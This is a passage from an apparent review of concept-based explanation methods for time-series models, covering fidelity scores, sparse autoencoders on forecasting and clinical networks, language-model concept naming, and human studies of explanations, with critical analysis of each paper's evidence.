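The first average covers results ranging from 30% in the worst direction to 99% in the best. The next two rows suggest that the old concepts still contain enough information to tell the faults apart, but a new classifier has to learn which faults they indicate.

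The best result comes from keeping the old cluster centres but changing the forecaster that produces the summaries. This is a drawback for explanation, because a concept's meaning can change. Suppose an engineer has named one concept "unexpected knocking". A forecaster trained under the new condition may predict the knocking, and the same vibration would then fall under another concept. This change wouldn't show up in the accuracy, because the classifier is retrained on the changed concepts.

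### Unfamiliar inputs

The shares of the concepts depend only on relative distances. A segment at distances of 11 and 12 from two concepts gets the same shares, 0.73 and 0.27, as one at distances of 1 and 2, although it resembles neither concept. The classifier sees only the shares, so it is equally confident about both. ConceptTime therefore calculates a separate fidelity score:

fidelity = exp(−average distance to the nearest concept / τ)

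Here τ is a typical distance in the training data. If τ is 1, the nearby segment has a fidelity of 0.37 and the distant one has almost 0. A system could pass the recording to a person when the score is low.

When the researchers added noise to the activity recordings, fidelity distinguished noisy recordings from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 for mild noise and 0.99 for strong noise, compared with about 0.5 for the classifier's own confidence. Random noise is easy to detect, though, because it increases the errors of any forecaster.

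The average AUC was only 0.67 on real changes between the bearing conditions, compared with 0.53 for the classifier's confidence. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of recordings from a new condition would also flag 72% of familiar ones, which is far too many for routine use.

Fidelity is also a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct. A segment can closely match a known concept and still lead to the wrong label. On the seizure data, the researchers ranked predictions by fidelity and by the classifier's confidence, then measured each ranking's excess error compared with a perfect ranking. The excess error was about nine times higher for fidelity.

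### Deleting segments

To test whether fidelity identifies the segments the classifier relies on, the researchers deleted each recording's segments one at a time, starting with those closest to a concept. They tracked accuracy and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means accuracy fell sooner, so the ranking put important segments first.

Fidelity had the lowest area on the seizure data, 0.804. On daily activities, GradientSHAP did slightly better, with 0.411 against fidelity's 0.418. GradientSHAP, an attribution method, estimates Shapley values from the classifier's gradients, so its ranking depends on the classifier's behavior, whereas fidelity only measures how typical a segment is. Fidelity may do well because typical segments have clear concept assignments, and deleting them removes more definite information.

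Deletion meant replacing a segment's shares with zeros, which can't occur in real data because the shares always add up to 1. The researchers repeated the seizure test, this time replacing them with equal shares for every concept. The areas were 0.751 for fidelity, 0.763 for GradientSHAP and 0.788 for a random order, so even the best ranking was only modestly better than chance. The test also deletes whole segments, so it can't show whether the classifier responds to a particular concept as its name suggests. That would take a different experiment, such as replacing one concept with another.

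### Naming the concepts

More concepts generally made ConceptTime more accurate. Increasing the number from 8 to 128 raised accuracy from 80.2% to 86.8% on daily activities, from 73.7% to 76.2% on sleep and from 98.1% to 98.5% on seizures. The researchers chose 32 as the default to keep the list short enough to inspect, although this reduced accuracy by up to 2.2 points.

Each concept is initially identified only by a number. In the seizure data, concept 2 was the most common during seizures and concept 7 at other times. To interpret a concept, a user can look at the training segments nearest to its centre and at their average statistics, but Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning still depends on human interpretation.

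Grouping segments by their relation to a forecast can make this harder. It lets ConceptTime separate two flat segments with different histories, but it can also put segments with visibly different shapes under one concept. An accurate name might then be "a stretch that the forecaster predicted badly", which partly describes the forecaster. A neurologist would still need to find out whether those stretches reflect epileptic activity, muscle movement or a loose electrode.

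## Sparse autoencoders and the naming of what they find

A sparse autoencoder can represent several patterns at once, whereas ECLAD-ts allows only one cluster per time step. It expresses a network's activations as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The technique became popular for interpreting language models, and several groups applied it to time-series models in 2026. Dictionary entries, like clusters, are initially identified only by number, so someone still has to work out what each one means.

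### Encoder, dictionary and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes a list of activations x and calculates how strongly each dictionary entry is present:

z = the k largest values of W(x − b) + c, and 0 for all the others

The decoder multiplies each entry by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is one dictionary entry. Training adjusts D, W, b and c to minimise the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², and leaves the original network unchanged. The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has units, so each entry can specialise in one pattern. The limit k keeps the number of active entries small.

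In an invented example, a layer has two units and the dictionary has three entries, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6). The offsets b and c are zero, the encoder scores each entry by its dot product with the activations, and k is 1.

| Activations | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Kept | Rebuilt activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 5 | C | (4, 3) | 0 |
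| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | A | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | C | (3.36, 2.52) | 0.36 |

In the first row, C scores 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, and five times C is exactly (4, 3). No entry lies in the direction of (3, 3), so the last row has some error. If such activations were common, training would probably move an entry towards them.

Another design doesn't fix the number of active entries. It adds a penalty to the loss instead:

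loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths)

The penalty makes entries look weaker than they are. If only C is used to rebuild (4, 3), a strength of z gives a loss of (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder gives C a strength of 4.5 instead of 5.

A low loss means that the dictionary preserves the activations. A particular entry may still have no effect on the network's prediction, and people may be unable to name it.

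### Why signals are harder

A standard sparse autoencoder handles one position at a time, such as a short stretch of one channel in a forecasting network or a single reading in a hospital record. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, point out that the dictionary entries it learns are often very local, whereas a clinical episode can involve many variables over many hours. Kidney failure, for example, might appear as rising creatinine in the blood and falling urine output over a day. A standard dictionary could have a separate entry for each change and nothing to connect them.

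*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) describes two further problems. One entry may represent different patterns in different channels, and two neighbouring stretches that look almost the same may activate different entries.

Activations at one position can contain information from the rest of the series, so a standard dictionary can represent some long patterns. But its training loss doesn't reward an entry for staying active while a pattern lasts.

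### Removing entries from Chronos

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) applied standard sparse autoencoders to Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model with 710 million parameters. Chronos learned from many kinds of series and can forecast new ones without further training. It converts each reading into one of 4,096 levels, much as a language model converts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

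Mishra trained separate autoencoders at six points in the network, each with 8,192 entries and k = 64. To test an entry, Mishra set its strength to zero, rebuilt the activations, put them back into the network and measured the forecast error on readings from electrical transformers. The error was measured with CRPS, which compares a range of possible forecasts with what happened. In a second test, Mishra removed up to 64 entries together.

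| Encoder layer | Average rise in error, one entry removed | Largest rise, one entry removed | Error as the number removed grew to 64 | Entries with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.05 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 | 4.9% |
| Middle | 5.15 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 | 25.8% |
| Final | 3.73 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 | 59.8% |

Mishra made 392 single removals, including a larger test of 200 entries in the final layer. Every removal increased the error, so Mishra concludes that the network uses every entry tested. The larger test makes this conclusion doubtful. Each of its 200 removals raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, but when Mishra removed all 200 entries together, the error barely changed, from 3.59 at the start to 3.58 at the end.

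If each entry had mattered, the forecasts should have become much worse. More likely, most of the 2.37 came from imperfect rebuilding, which affects the forecast whichever entry is removed. Comparing the forecast after each removal with the forecast from activations rebuilt with the full dictionary would separate the effect of removing an entry from the effect of rebuilding.

The middle layer gives better evidence. Half of the removals there raised the error by less than about 1.3, while one raised it by 38.61, a range that a constant rebuilding error can't explain. However, removing 64 entries together left the error at 25.32, less than the rise from that single entry. The test used only 256 windows with four sampled forecasts each, so the ranking of entries is probably rough.

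Mishra labelled the entries by running Chronos on artificial signals with known trends, cycles, jumps and noise. Each entry was labelled with the property its activity correlated with most, if the correlation was high enough. Only 17% of the 49,152 entries received a label. In the middle layer, 1,024 entries were labelled "level shift up" and only 45 "seasonality". Because removing entries from this layer also did the most damage, Mishra suggests that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on detecting repeating cycles.

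This conclusion depends on the most common labels in the layer rather than the labels of the entries that mattered most. The labels are also oddly lopsided, with fewer than ten entries for downward shifts. An entry that simply responds to high readings would also become more active after an upward shift, so some of the 1,024 entries may not detect changes.

### A dictionary for each channel

Liu and Xie designed TSAE for forecasting networks that keep the channels and time steps in order. Their main tests used PatchTST, which cuts each channel into short overlapping patches. TSAE rebuilds a patch's activations from a dictionary shared by all channels and a smaller one specific to the patch's channel. A shared entry can represent a rise that looks similar in every channel, while a channel-specific entry can represent a pattern found only in oil temperature.

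TSAE also uses one calculation to determine whether an entry is present and another to determine how strong it is. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first, which should avoid the shrinkage from 5 to 4.5 in the example above.

To discourage unnecessary switching between entries, the training loss includes

w · (sum of the absolute changes in strength from one patch to the next)

with w = exp(−d²/2), where d measures how much the two patches of signal differ. If d is 0.1, w is 0.995 and any change in the entries counts almost fully. If d is 2, w is only 0.14, so the entries can change freely when the signal does. A final round of training penalises changes in the network's forecast caused by the rebuilding.

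Liu and Xie also propose a set of tests called TSEVAL, because a dictionary can do well on one measure and badly on another. The tests cover reconstruction accuracy, purity (whether an entry is active mainly in one kind of context), physical calibration and the effect on forecasts. For calibration, they correlate an entry's strength with eight measurements of the signal's shape, such as slope and volatility. They then fit a line using the most strongly correlated measurement and calculate how far the strengths depart from it.

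The researchers compared TSAE with four other sparse autoencoders on three sets of transformer readings and one of weather data. All five had 2,048 entries for each patch, with around 256 active. In each cell below, the first figure is for TSAE and the second is for the standard design with a penalty on strengths. Lower figures are better, except for shape correlation.

| Data | Change in forecast (× 1,000) | Switching rate | Shape correlation | Calibration error |
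|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5.10 / 5.33 | 0.073 / 0.181 | 0.541 / 0.653 | 0.624 / 0.567 |
| ETTh2 | 2.70 / 3.66 | 0.050 / 0.106 | 0.571 / 0.600 | 0.595 / 0.581 |
| ETTm1 | 5.00 / 5.50 | 0.047 / 0.135 | 0.571 / 0.565 | 0.673 / 0.608 |
| Weather | 2.52 / 3.37 | 0.019 / 0.055 | 0.310 / 0.310 | 0.768 / 0.725 |

TSAE preserved the forecasts best and switched entries least of all five designs. Part of its advantage in preserving forecasts comes from extra training for that purpose, which the other designs didn't have. On DLinear, a simpler forecasting model, another design preserved the forecasts better.

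The penalty on switching had little effect. Removing it raised the switching rate on ETTh1 from 0.086 to 0.091, whereas removing the private dictionaries raised it to 0.145.

The calibration results are disappointing, because the standard design had a lower error on all four datasets even though its penalty shrinks the strengths. The test may not detect this shrinkage, because subtracting the same amount from every strength leaves the correlation with slope unchanged. The main results give a related score called selectivity instead of purity, and TSAE came first on it only on ETTh1. On ETTh2, all five designs scored about 0.33, below the 0.5 that chance would normally give, so those scores are hard to read as evidence of purity.

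To measure the effect on forecasts, Liu and Xie deleted single entries and compared each result with the forecast from the full rebuilt activations, which avoids the main problem in the Chronos study. They chose entries whose strength followed a recognisable property, and paired each with a control that was active about as often but had a weaker correlation. Deleting the chosen shared entries changed the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as deleting the controls. For private entries, the ratio was 3.0 on ETTh1 but only 1.1 and 1.3 on the other two sets of transformer readings. The test used one training run and 12 samples per entry, so it shows that some recognisable entries matter, but not how many.

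### A dictionary learned from outside the model

Researchers can inspect the activations of Chronos and PatchTST, but a company may offer a forecasting model only as an online service. *TimeSAE* therefore applies the sparse autoencoder to the signal instead of the activations. Its encoder turns a signal x into concept values, and its decoder turns those values into a reconstructed signal x̃. A concept value becomes 0 unless it exceeds that concept's learned threshold. With a threshold of 1, for example, 0.8 becomes 0 and 1.5 stays 1.5.

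A dictionary of signals could describe the data without describing the model. To connect the two, training also minimises

‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²

where f is the model under explanation. The rebuilt signal must therefore lead to nearly the same prediction as the original. This term made a large difference. On artificial signals with known important features, the score for locating them was 0.741 with the full training loss and 0.531 without this term. An ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.521.

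One more term mixes concept values from different signals, decodes the mixture, and checks that the encoder recovers the mixed values. Another encourages changes to the same concept to have similar effects on predictions.

The researchers measured faithfulness by setting the relevant concepts to zero, decoding the altered signal and calculating the squared change in the prediction. TimeSAE scored highest on three of five datasets. An earlier method, CounTS, scored slightly higher than TimeSAE on heartbeats (1.86 against 1.78) and on recordings of long-jump athletes (1.89 against 1.86).

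This score has the same weakness as the single removals in Chronos. It compares the altered signal with the original, so a poorly rebuilt signal would score above zero even if no concept had been removed. The score also rises when a method removes more of the signal. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the method chose the right concepts.

### Concepts with variables and time windows

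Yeo and colleagues designed the temporal island sparse autoencoder (TI-SAE) for hospital records, in which nurses and machines record different variables at irregular times. Their data covered the first 48 hours of 28,626 intensive care episodes from the MIMIC-III database and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, with up to 135 variables. The networks they sought to explain predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay of more than seven days.

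TI-SAE first arranges a network's activations in a grid, with one cell for each hour and variable. Each of its 1,280 concepts has a strength at hour t:

strength(t) = Σ_v w_v · (h_(t,v) · d) + b, or 0 if this is negative

Here h_(t,v) is the list of activations for variable v in hour t, d is the direction the concept detects, and w_v is that variable's weight. The sum covers only variables with a reading in hour t. Each concept can have non-zero weights on at most five variables in the encoder and three in the decoder.

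The concept also has up to four time windows, which the paper calls islands. Each is a bell-shaped curve:

window(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the centre and σ the width. Suppose an invented kidney concept gives creatinine a weight of 0.5, urea 0.3 and urine output 0.2. At hour 23, their activations match the direction d by 4, 2 and 2, so with b = 0 the strength is 2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3. If the window has its centre at hour 20 and a width of 3, its value at hour 23 is 0.61, which reduces the strength to 1.8. By hour 29 the window is almost 0.

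A concept's variables and direction are the same for every patient, but a small network calculates its windows separately for each patient from the concept's strength over time. These windows mark when the concept occurs in that patient. TI-SAE keeps the 128 strongest windows out of 5,120 candidates, and the decoder rebuilds the grid from them. Other loss terms keep a concept's windows apart and encourage its variables to come from the same group, such as kidney or breathing measurements. The researchers defined ten such groups in advance.

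The dictionary learns to reconstruct the model's activations without regard to the prediction, so it describes what the model represents. A second network, the selector, then learns which windows the model uses for each patient's prediction. Its training favours a set of windows that reproduces the original prediction by itself and whose removal weakens that prediction.

### Deletion scores on five networks

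Yeo and colleagues tested the explanations by changing the most important readings, from the top 10% to the top 50%, and averaging the effect on the prediction. A higher average means the method picked more influential readings. In the main test, they replaced each reading with the patient's nearest reading of the same variable in time. They also tried deleting the readings and replacing them with the variable's median.

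Each cell gives TI-SAE's score followed by the best score among the other methods.

| Network | Nearest reading | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.197 / 0.191 | 0.092 / 0.100 |
| The same with pretraining | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.071 / 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.118 / 0.143 | 0.099 / 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.074 / 0.100 | 0.038 / 0.071 |
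| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.067 / 0.252 | 0.015 / 0.106 |

TI-SAE leads on four networks in the main test, which replaces each marked reading with the nearest one. It leads on two when marked readings are deleted and on only one when they are replaced with medians. The researchers prefer the nearest reading because it gives more realistic records, but this choice may favour TI-SAE, which marks whole stretches of time. If an attribution method marks only one blood-pressure reading, the reading from an hour earlier may be almost identical, so replacing it changes little.

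On STraTS, TI-SAE fails in every version of the test. In the main version, it scores 0.016, not far above the 0.007 for random readings. Yeo and colleagues explain that STraTS averages its activations in a way that doesn't keep information about each variable in its own place. A cell for lactate may hold information about several other variables, so a concept with a high weight for lactate no longer identifies the lactate readings as important.

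This failure did not show up in reconstruction accuracy. The similarity between the reconstructed and original activations was 0.87 for STraTS, the same as for BAT and higher than the 0.83 for the pretrained transformer.

The researchers also used a standard score of organ failure to check whether the readings marked as important were medically severe. For the discrete transformer, TI-SAE scored 0.756 when explaining predictions of death in MIMIC-III but 0.312 for long stays in MIMIC-IV, where 0.5 would be chance in both cases. A low value needn't mean that the explanation is wrong, since a network may predict a short stay from healthy readings.

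### Readability by design

TI-SAE's variable weights are essential to its deletion scores, which fell by 58% to 75% without the limit on how many variables a concept can use. The time windows and the grouping of variables made little difference to these scores, but they made the concepts more readable. With both removed, the concepts were no longer confined to particular periods, and channel coherence fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. Channel coherence measures how well a concept's variables fit into a single one of the ten clinical groups.

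Two dictionaries can therefore be about equally good at finding influential readings, even if one has clear kidney and breathing concepts and the other has mixtures that a doctor would struggle to describe. The clear concepts come largely from the researchers' design, because the training loss rewards the autoencoder for organising information by organ. A clinician who sees a kidney concept shouldn't conclude that the network itself organises information this way.

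This doesn't make the readable dictionary wrong. If both dictionaries describe the network's internal patterns equally well, it makes sense to use the one people can understand. But the deletion test can't show that they do, because it removes readings rather than concepts.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted the 26 concepts that the selector ranked highest, which changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170. Deleting 26 of the selected concepts in random order changed it by 0.099. The ranking therefore contains information about the prediction, but the test gives no reason to prefer the names or groupings.

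### Training the dictionary again

The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and matched each concept to its closest counterpart. They also trained dictionaries on the other four networks and matched those concepts to the discrete transformer's. The table shows how many pairs shared at least two of their three main variables and how strongly the paired concepts' activity correlated across patients.

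| Comparison | Pairs sharing two or more variables | Correlation across patients |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, dictionary and selector retrained | 77% | 0.41 |
| Different networks | 78% to 88% | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Random matching | about 1% | 0.05 to 0.09 |

The groups of variables are stable, but a correlation of 0.41 means that two matched concepts are often active to different degrees in the same patient. Retraining the dictionary could change the explanation a doctor sees, even though the predictive network has not changed.

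The groups also overlap as much between different networks as between runs on the same network. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the data largely determine the groups. A stable concept such as "creatinine, urea and urine output" may therefore reveal more about which measurements vary together in hospital patients than about a particular network.

The selector was more consistent. When the researchers kept the dictionary fixed and retrained only the selector, two runs shared about 53 of their 64 top concepts for a typical patient. None of these tests involved retraining the same predictive network from new starting weights, the change that reversed some of the TCAV results for heart models.

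A separate test applied the dictionary from MIMIC-III to later patients in MIMIC-IV. The deletion score fell only from 0.149 to 0.130, but the number of concepts that were never active rose from 26 to 440. Both databases come from the same hospital, so how well the dictionary works at other hospitals remains unknown.

### Names from a language model

Before it is named, a TI-SAE concept is a number with some variables and windows. To name it, Yeo and colleagues gave a language model the concept's main variables, the odds of death when it was active, and readings from up to ten example patients. The language model gave the name "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia" to a concept that combined poor circulation in the skin, high lactate and a drug that raises blood pressure. Unlike the names in ConceptTS, a TI-SAE name has to fit a concept that already exists.

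Four clinicians with at least ten years' experience rated 30 of the names on a five-point scale, where 4 means mostly accurate. Their averages ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and nobody gave a name the lowest rating. Agreement between individual clinicians was weaker, with kappa values between 0.11 and 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Six names received a 2, meaning "partially related but misleading", from at least one clinician. A common complaint was that a name was too specific. For example, it might specify cardiogenic shock, which starts in the heart, when the variables couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

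The clinicians saw the same information as the language model, so they judged whether the name suited examples already used to create it. A name that fits ten strong examples may fail on weaker ones, so a stricter test would be to give them the name and a set of new patients and have them predict where the concept is active.

Some names also leave out part of the concept. The concept called "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" includes a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients often have severe acidosis. "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability" gives weight to a heart-failure marker that nobody measured in the example patients. The network may have inferred something about the marker from other readings, but the records can't confirm this.

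The researchers then used the names to explain individual predictions. A language model wrote one explanation from the selected concepts and another from the highest-scoring single readings, and a second language model compared 50 of these pairs. Against integrated gradients, the second model chose TI-SAE 33 times to 15 for reasoning in concepts and 32 times to 18 for usefulness in making decisions. On faithfulness, it chose TI-SAE 15 times to 11 and chose neither in the other 24 pairs. The four clinicians also preferred TI-SAE on the first two questions and were almost evenly split on faithfulness.

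Without the names, TI-SAE's explanations no longer clearly beat those from single readings, so much of their advantage came from the language model's labels rather than the underlying windows and weights. Yeo and colleagues respond that the labels depend on a dictionary shared by all patients, which point attributions lack. That argument holds against integrated gradients, but clusters of activations can also be shared across patients. They had made 50 such clusters for the deletion tests, and naming those too would have shown how much TI-SAE's own structure adds.

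A reader also can't judge faithfulness from the text alone. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with medical knowledge can write a convincing explanation from almost any input. An explanation such as "The patient is in shock" may be true and well written but unrelated to what the network used.

### Names from known examples

*TimeSAE* relies on people to name the concepts instead. After training, a user defines some concepts and supplies samples that contain them. As with concept activation regions, kernel classifiers learn to distinguish the dictionary's activity on these samples from its activity on random ones. In the long-jump recordings, experts have marked the run-up, take-off, flight and landing, so a classifier could learn to recognise the dictionary's activity during take-off.

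The classifier's accuracy on new recordings measures how well a name obtained this way fits. A wrong name is less likely to pass this test than a rating of ten examples. However, the classifier can combine many entries, so high accuracy shows that the dictionary contains information about take-off without showing that any single entry means "take-off". Like a TCAR score, accuracy also doesn't measure how much the concept influences the prediction. And as with any hand-built concept, the user has to think of it first, so an entry for something unexpected, such as the camera angle, could remain unnamed.

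## How hand-built and learned concepts compare

A direct comparison would explain the same trained network twice, once with hand-built concepts and once with learned ones, then test which explanation matches the network better and which one people understand better. Published comparisons do only part of this. Some measure accuracy, some show people only one kind of explanation, and the most general claims are based on argument.

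### Fixed statistics against learned concepts

Abeywickrama and colleagues compared ConceptTime with catch22, a set of 22 signal statistics that Lubba and colleagues published in 2019. The catch22 formulas are the same for every dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy with all the training labels. The last column covers Ming and colleagues' prototype network and two codebook methods, VQShape and TOTEM.

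| Data | catch22 | ConceptTime | Three other learned methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily activities (UCI-HAR) | 58.9 | 88.9 | 72.2 to 84.1 |
| Seizures (Epilepsy) | 88.3 | 98.4 | 90.4 to 96.9 |
| Sleep stages (Sleep-EDF) | 71.4 | 78.2 | 60.0 to 67.8 |
| Average of ten UEA datasets | 43.3 | 71.8 | 52.6 to 59.8 |

ConceptTime beat catch22 in every comparison, but the other three learned methods didn't. On sleep, catch22 was more accurate than all three. With 1% of the labels, catch22's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on seizures and 2.8 on sleep, although the paper claims that every competing interpretable method degraded sharply. ConceptTime lost 7.9 points on sleep and ended up less than two points ahead of catch22.

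catch22 may not have been a hand-built vocabulary in this test. The paper lists it as a separate method, but elsewhere describes the comparison as replacing ConceptTime's segment summaries with catch22 "on identical patches and clusters". If the second description is right, the researchers clustered the statistics into numbered concepts, and a user would see those instead of 22 quantities with known formulas.

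### What the segment summaries contain

Another experiment isolated the effect of the summaries. Abeywickrama and colleagues kept the segments and the number of concepts (32) fixed and changed only the numbers describing each segment. These are the percentage accuracies:

| Summary of each segment | Activities | Seizures | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast statistics | 87.7 | 96.4 | 74.4 |
| Raw-shape statistics | 42.7 | 94.6 | 59.0 |
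| Distribution statistics | 72.8 | 97.2 | 72.3 |

The 45-point gap on activities seems to support the researchers' view that deviations from the forecast matter more than the shape of the signal, but there is also a simpler difference in whether the two summaries record each channel's level. The forecast statistics include the segment's length and an average predicted mean and variance for every channel, which makes 19 numbers for nine channels. The raw-shape, distribution and entropy statistics together have only 16 numbers, however many channels there are, so the raw-shape statistics can't include a separate level for each channel.

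The average level of the signal matters a great deal in these data, because three of the six activities are sitting, standing and lying down, which differ mainly in the tilt of a phone worn at the waist. As in the knee recordings, posture shows up in the average level, which is C-SHAP's "Bias" concept. Much of the gap may therefore come from including the average level, which a person could have defined with a formula.

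Missing levels probably don't explain all of the low accuracy. If the six activities were equally common, a classifier that recognised all three kinds of walking and guessed among the three postures would be right 67% of the time. The raw-shape statistics reached 42.7%, so they must have lost information about movement too, perhaps by combining nine channels into so few numbers.

On the seizure data, which have a single channel, the gap shrinks to 1.8 points, and the distribution statistics beat both. On the sleep data, which also have a single channel, the forecast statistics still lead the raw-shape ones by 15 points. Their predicted variance may reflect the size of the brain waves, which a statistic such as the main frequency ignores. The catch22 comparison could also leave out useful information if the researchers computed its statistics on signals shifted to an average of zero. Adding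 each channel's average to catch22 would be an easy way to check this.

Even a fair accuracy test would only show which concepts contain more information about the labels. Thirty extra points of accuracy don't make "concept 17" easier to understand than "average level". The best black-box model was more accurate on the activity data than any of these methods, and it provides no concepts.

### Learned features that match clinical terms

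Another comparison is whether learned concepts include the ones experts would have defined. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries on a network pretrained on ECGs. For each of 16 diagnoses, they found the single entry whose strength best separated recordings with and without the diagnosis. These entries had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single units of the original layer. For abnormal waveforms, such as a wide QRS complex, the figures were 0.90 and 0.83.

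The dictionary therefore covers many of the concepts cardiologists use, although its training used no diagnoses. Its advantage over single units is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because a good match by chance is more likely among 8,192 entries than among 768 units. The researchers also selected and scored the entries on the same test recordings. Selecting them on one half of the recordings and scoring them on the other would remove this bias.

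The method still needs a diagnosis to find the matching entry. Duan and colleagues argue that a dictionary can contain waveform details for which doctors have no standard term, which tests with predefined labels cannot discover. A language model describes such an entry based on the stretches of ECG that activate it most. The model must then predict from its description alone how active the entry will be on new recordings.

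This tests a name more strictly than the clinicians' ratings of TI-SAE did, because a description that fits only the chosen examples should fail. However, the researchers first exclude entries that are rarely active, nearly constant or spread across many ECG leads, so the results don't cover the whole dictionary. A description may also help a language model without helping a doctor.

A correct description can still be hard to use. Yeo and colleagues found that when a TI-SAE concept combines variables measured at different rates, most of the visible readings come from the variables measured most often. A doctor looking at the concept might see a clear change in temperature and overlook a less frequent blood test, even though the dictionary gives it substantial weight.

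### Three learned explanations tested on people

Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Example or Prototype?*, tested how well people could use concept explanations of time series. All three of their methods learn the concepts and explain whole classes:

- The first method clusters a trained network's activations and shows the real signal nearest to each cluster centre.
- Model-specific prototypes come from a classifier trained together with an autoencoder. The classifier bases its decision on the distance to each prototype, and the decoder turns the prototypes into curves.
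- Model-agnostic prototypes, the researchers' own proposal, come from a separate autoencoder, trained both to rebuild the signals and to preserve the network's predictions. Clustering the compressed signals gives the prototypes.

The participants were 75 students and research staff who worked on safety-critical systems. In each survey, they saw two labelled curves for each of two classes and then labelled 15 new signals. They labelled both heartbeats and artificial sensor signals. Guessing would be right half the time. Excluding repeat surveys and people who did worse than chance left 2,190 answers from 73 people.

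| Explanation | Heartbeats (% correct) | Artificial signals (% correct) | Both (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples | 68.1 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Model-specific prototypes | 64.3 | 70.1 | 67.2 |
| Model-agnostic prototypes | 75.8 | 82.7 | 79.3 |

Obermair and colleagues suggest that their prototypes helped because they leave out noise and other unimportant detail. The prototypes' lead over real examples is less certain than the paper implies. The paper reports margins of error of ±2.2 and ±2.4 points, so the two ranges don't overlap. But the subgroup results imply only about 800 and 690 answers, which would give margins of ±2.8 and ±3.3 points and a slight overlap. The true margins are even wider, because each person gave 30 answers and answers from one person tend to be alike.

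People who knew machine learning did no better overall than people who didn't. On the artificial signals, people who didn't know machine learning did about equally well with real examples (80.0%) and model-agnostic prototypes (78.5%). The best form of explanation may therefore depend on the audience.

The researchers also tried to measure quality without people. For each signal, they calculated how similar it was to every other signal, first using the signals themselves and then using the concepts that represented them. A low score means the concepts preserve these similarities. Model-agnostic prototypes did best on six of twelve datasets, real examples on four and model-specific prototypes on two.

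This score only partly predicted the human results. On the artificial signals, real examples and model-specific prototypes both scored 4.7, but people were right 79.4% of the time with real examples and 70.1% of the time with the prototypes. On heartbeats, real examples had the worst score of the three (8.1, against 5.8 for model-specific prototypes), yet people did better with real examples than with those prototypes. A score used in place of measuring people's understanding can evidently rank explanations wrongly.

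The study doesn't include a hand-built explanation, although one was readily available. The paper's introduction to the heartbeat data describes a normal beat as having a high R peak and recovering quickly from its lowest point, unlike an ischaemic beat (one affected by poor blood supply). Giving some participants that description instead of the curves would have provided a direct comparison between the two kinds of explanation, which this literature lacks.

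### Agreement, preference and prediction

Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues (2019) had already asked people about a hand-built explanation in *TSXplain*, a system that explains why a network classified a machine's readings as abnormal. It uses gradients to find the most influential points and calculates statistics such as the number of peaks and the largest shift in level. Rules written by the researchers turn the results into text, with a detailed version for experts and a simpler one for novices.

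Seven experts and six novices judged explanations of 20 series by answering "agree" or "disagree". In most answers, they judged the explanations relevant and correct, but the experts found them insufficient in 20% of their answers and the novices in 22.5%. Nobody saw a competing explanation or a deliberately wrong one, so the study can't show whether participants agreed because they understood the explanations, were being polite, or simply liked clear sentences.

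Munir and colleagues also replaced the points named in the explanations with a straight line. This changed 73.0% of the predictions, or 87.3% when they replaced the neighbouring points as well. The result supports the choice of points but gives little evidence that the statistics in the text matter to the network, because a signal could have an unusual number of peaks without this affecting the prediction. The data were also artificial, with single abnormal points in the torque or temperature readings, which is about the easiest pattern to describe. The researchers acknowledge that their rules don't transfer easily to other tasks.

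Newer work often measures preference or brevity. In *Time is Not Enough* (2024), people ranked four attribution methods on seven datasets by how well each method's top feature explained a class. The study left out two other datasets because their important features were too hard to distinguish. This made the survey cleaner but removed the signals people most need help with. *UniCoMTE* (2025) treats an ECG explanation as more comprehensible if it highlights only a few variables. But short explanations can be obscure, as "the first few frequency components" was for the hand movements.

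Hand-built concepts remain largely untested with users. Jutte and colleagues call for an evaluation of C-SHAP among end users. In the ConceptCF paper, Jutte and colleagues argue that frequency bands and wavelets may not be interpretable enough, especially for people without domain knowledge, so they added parts such as Trend and Scale. Their argument is plausible, but their measurements of confidence and distance can't confirm it.

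*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), a study of text classifiers, used a better test. Participants first classified 20 texts from each of two collections without help. They then saw an explanation and predicted the model's answer. The models were right on 80% to 90% of these texts, so someone who simply classified every text correctly would mispredict the model's answer on the rest.

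The same design would work for the knee recordings. One group could see C-SHAP's scores and another the clusters from ECLAD-ts, and both could try to predict when the network mistakes sitting for standing. The researchers would have to hide which class each concept supports, because otherwise participants could add up the contributions without understanding the concepts.

### The argument for semantic alignment

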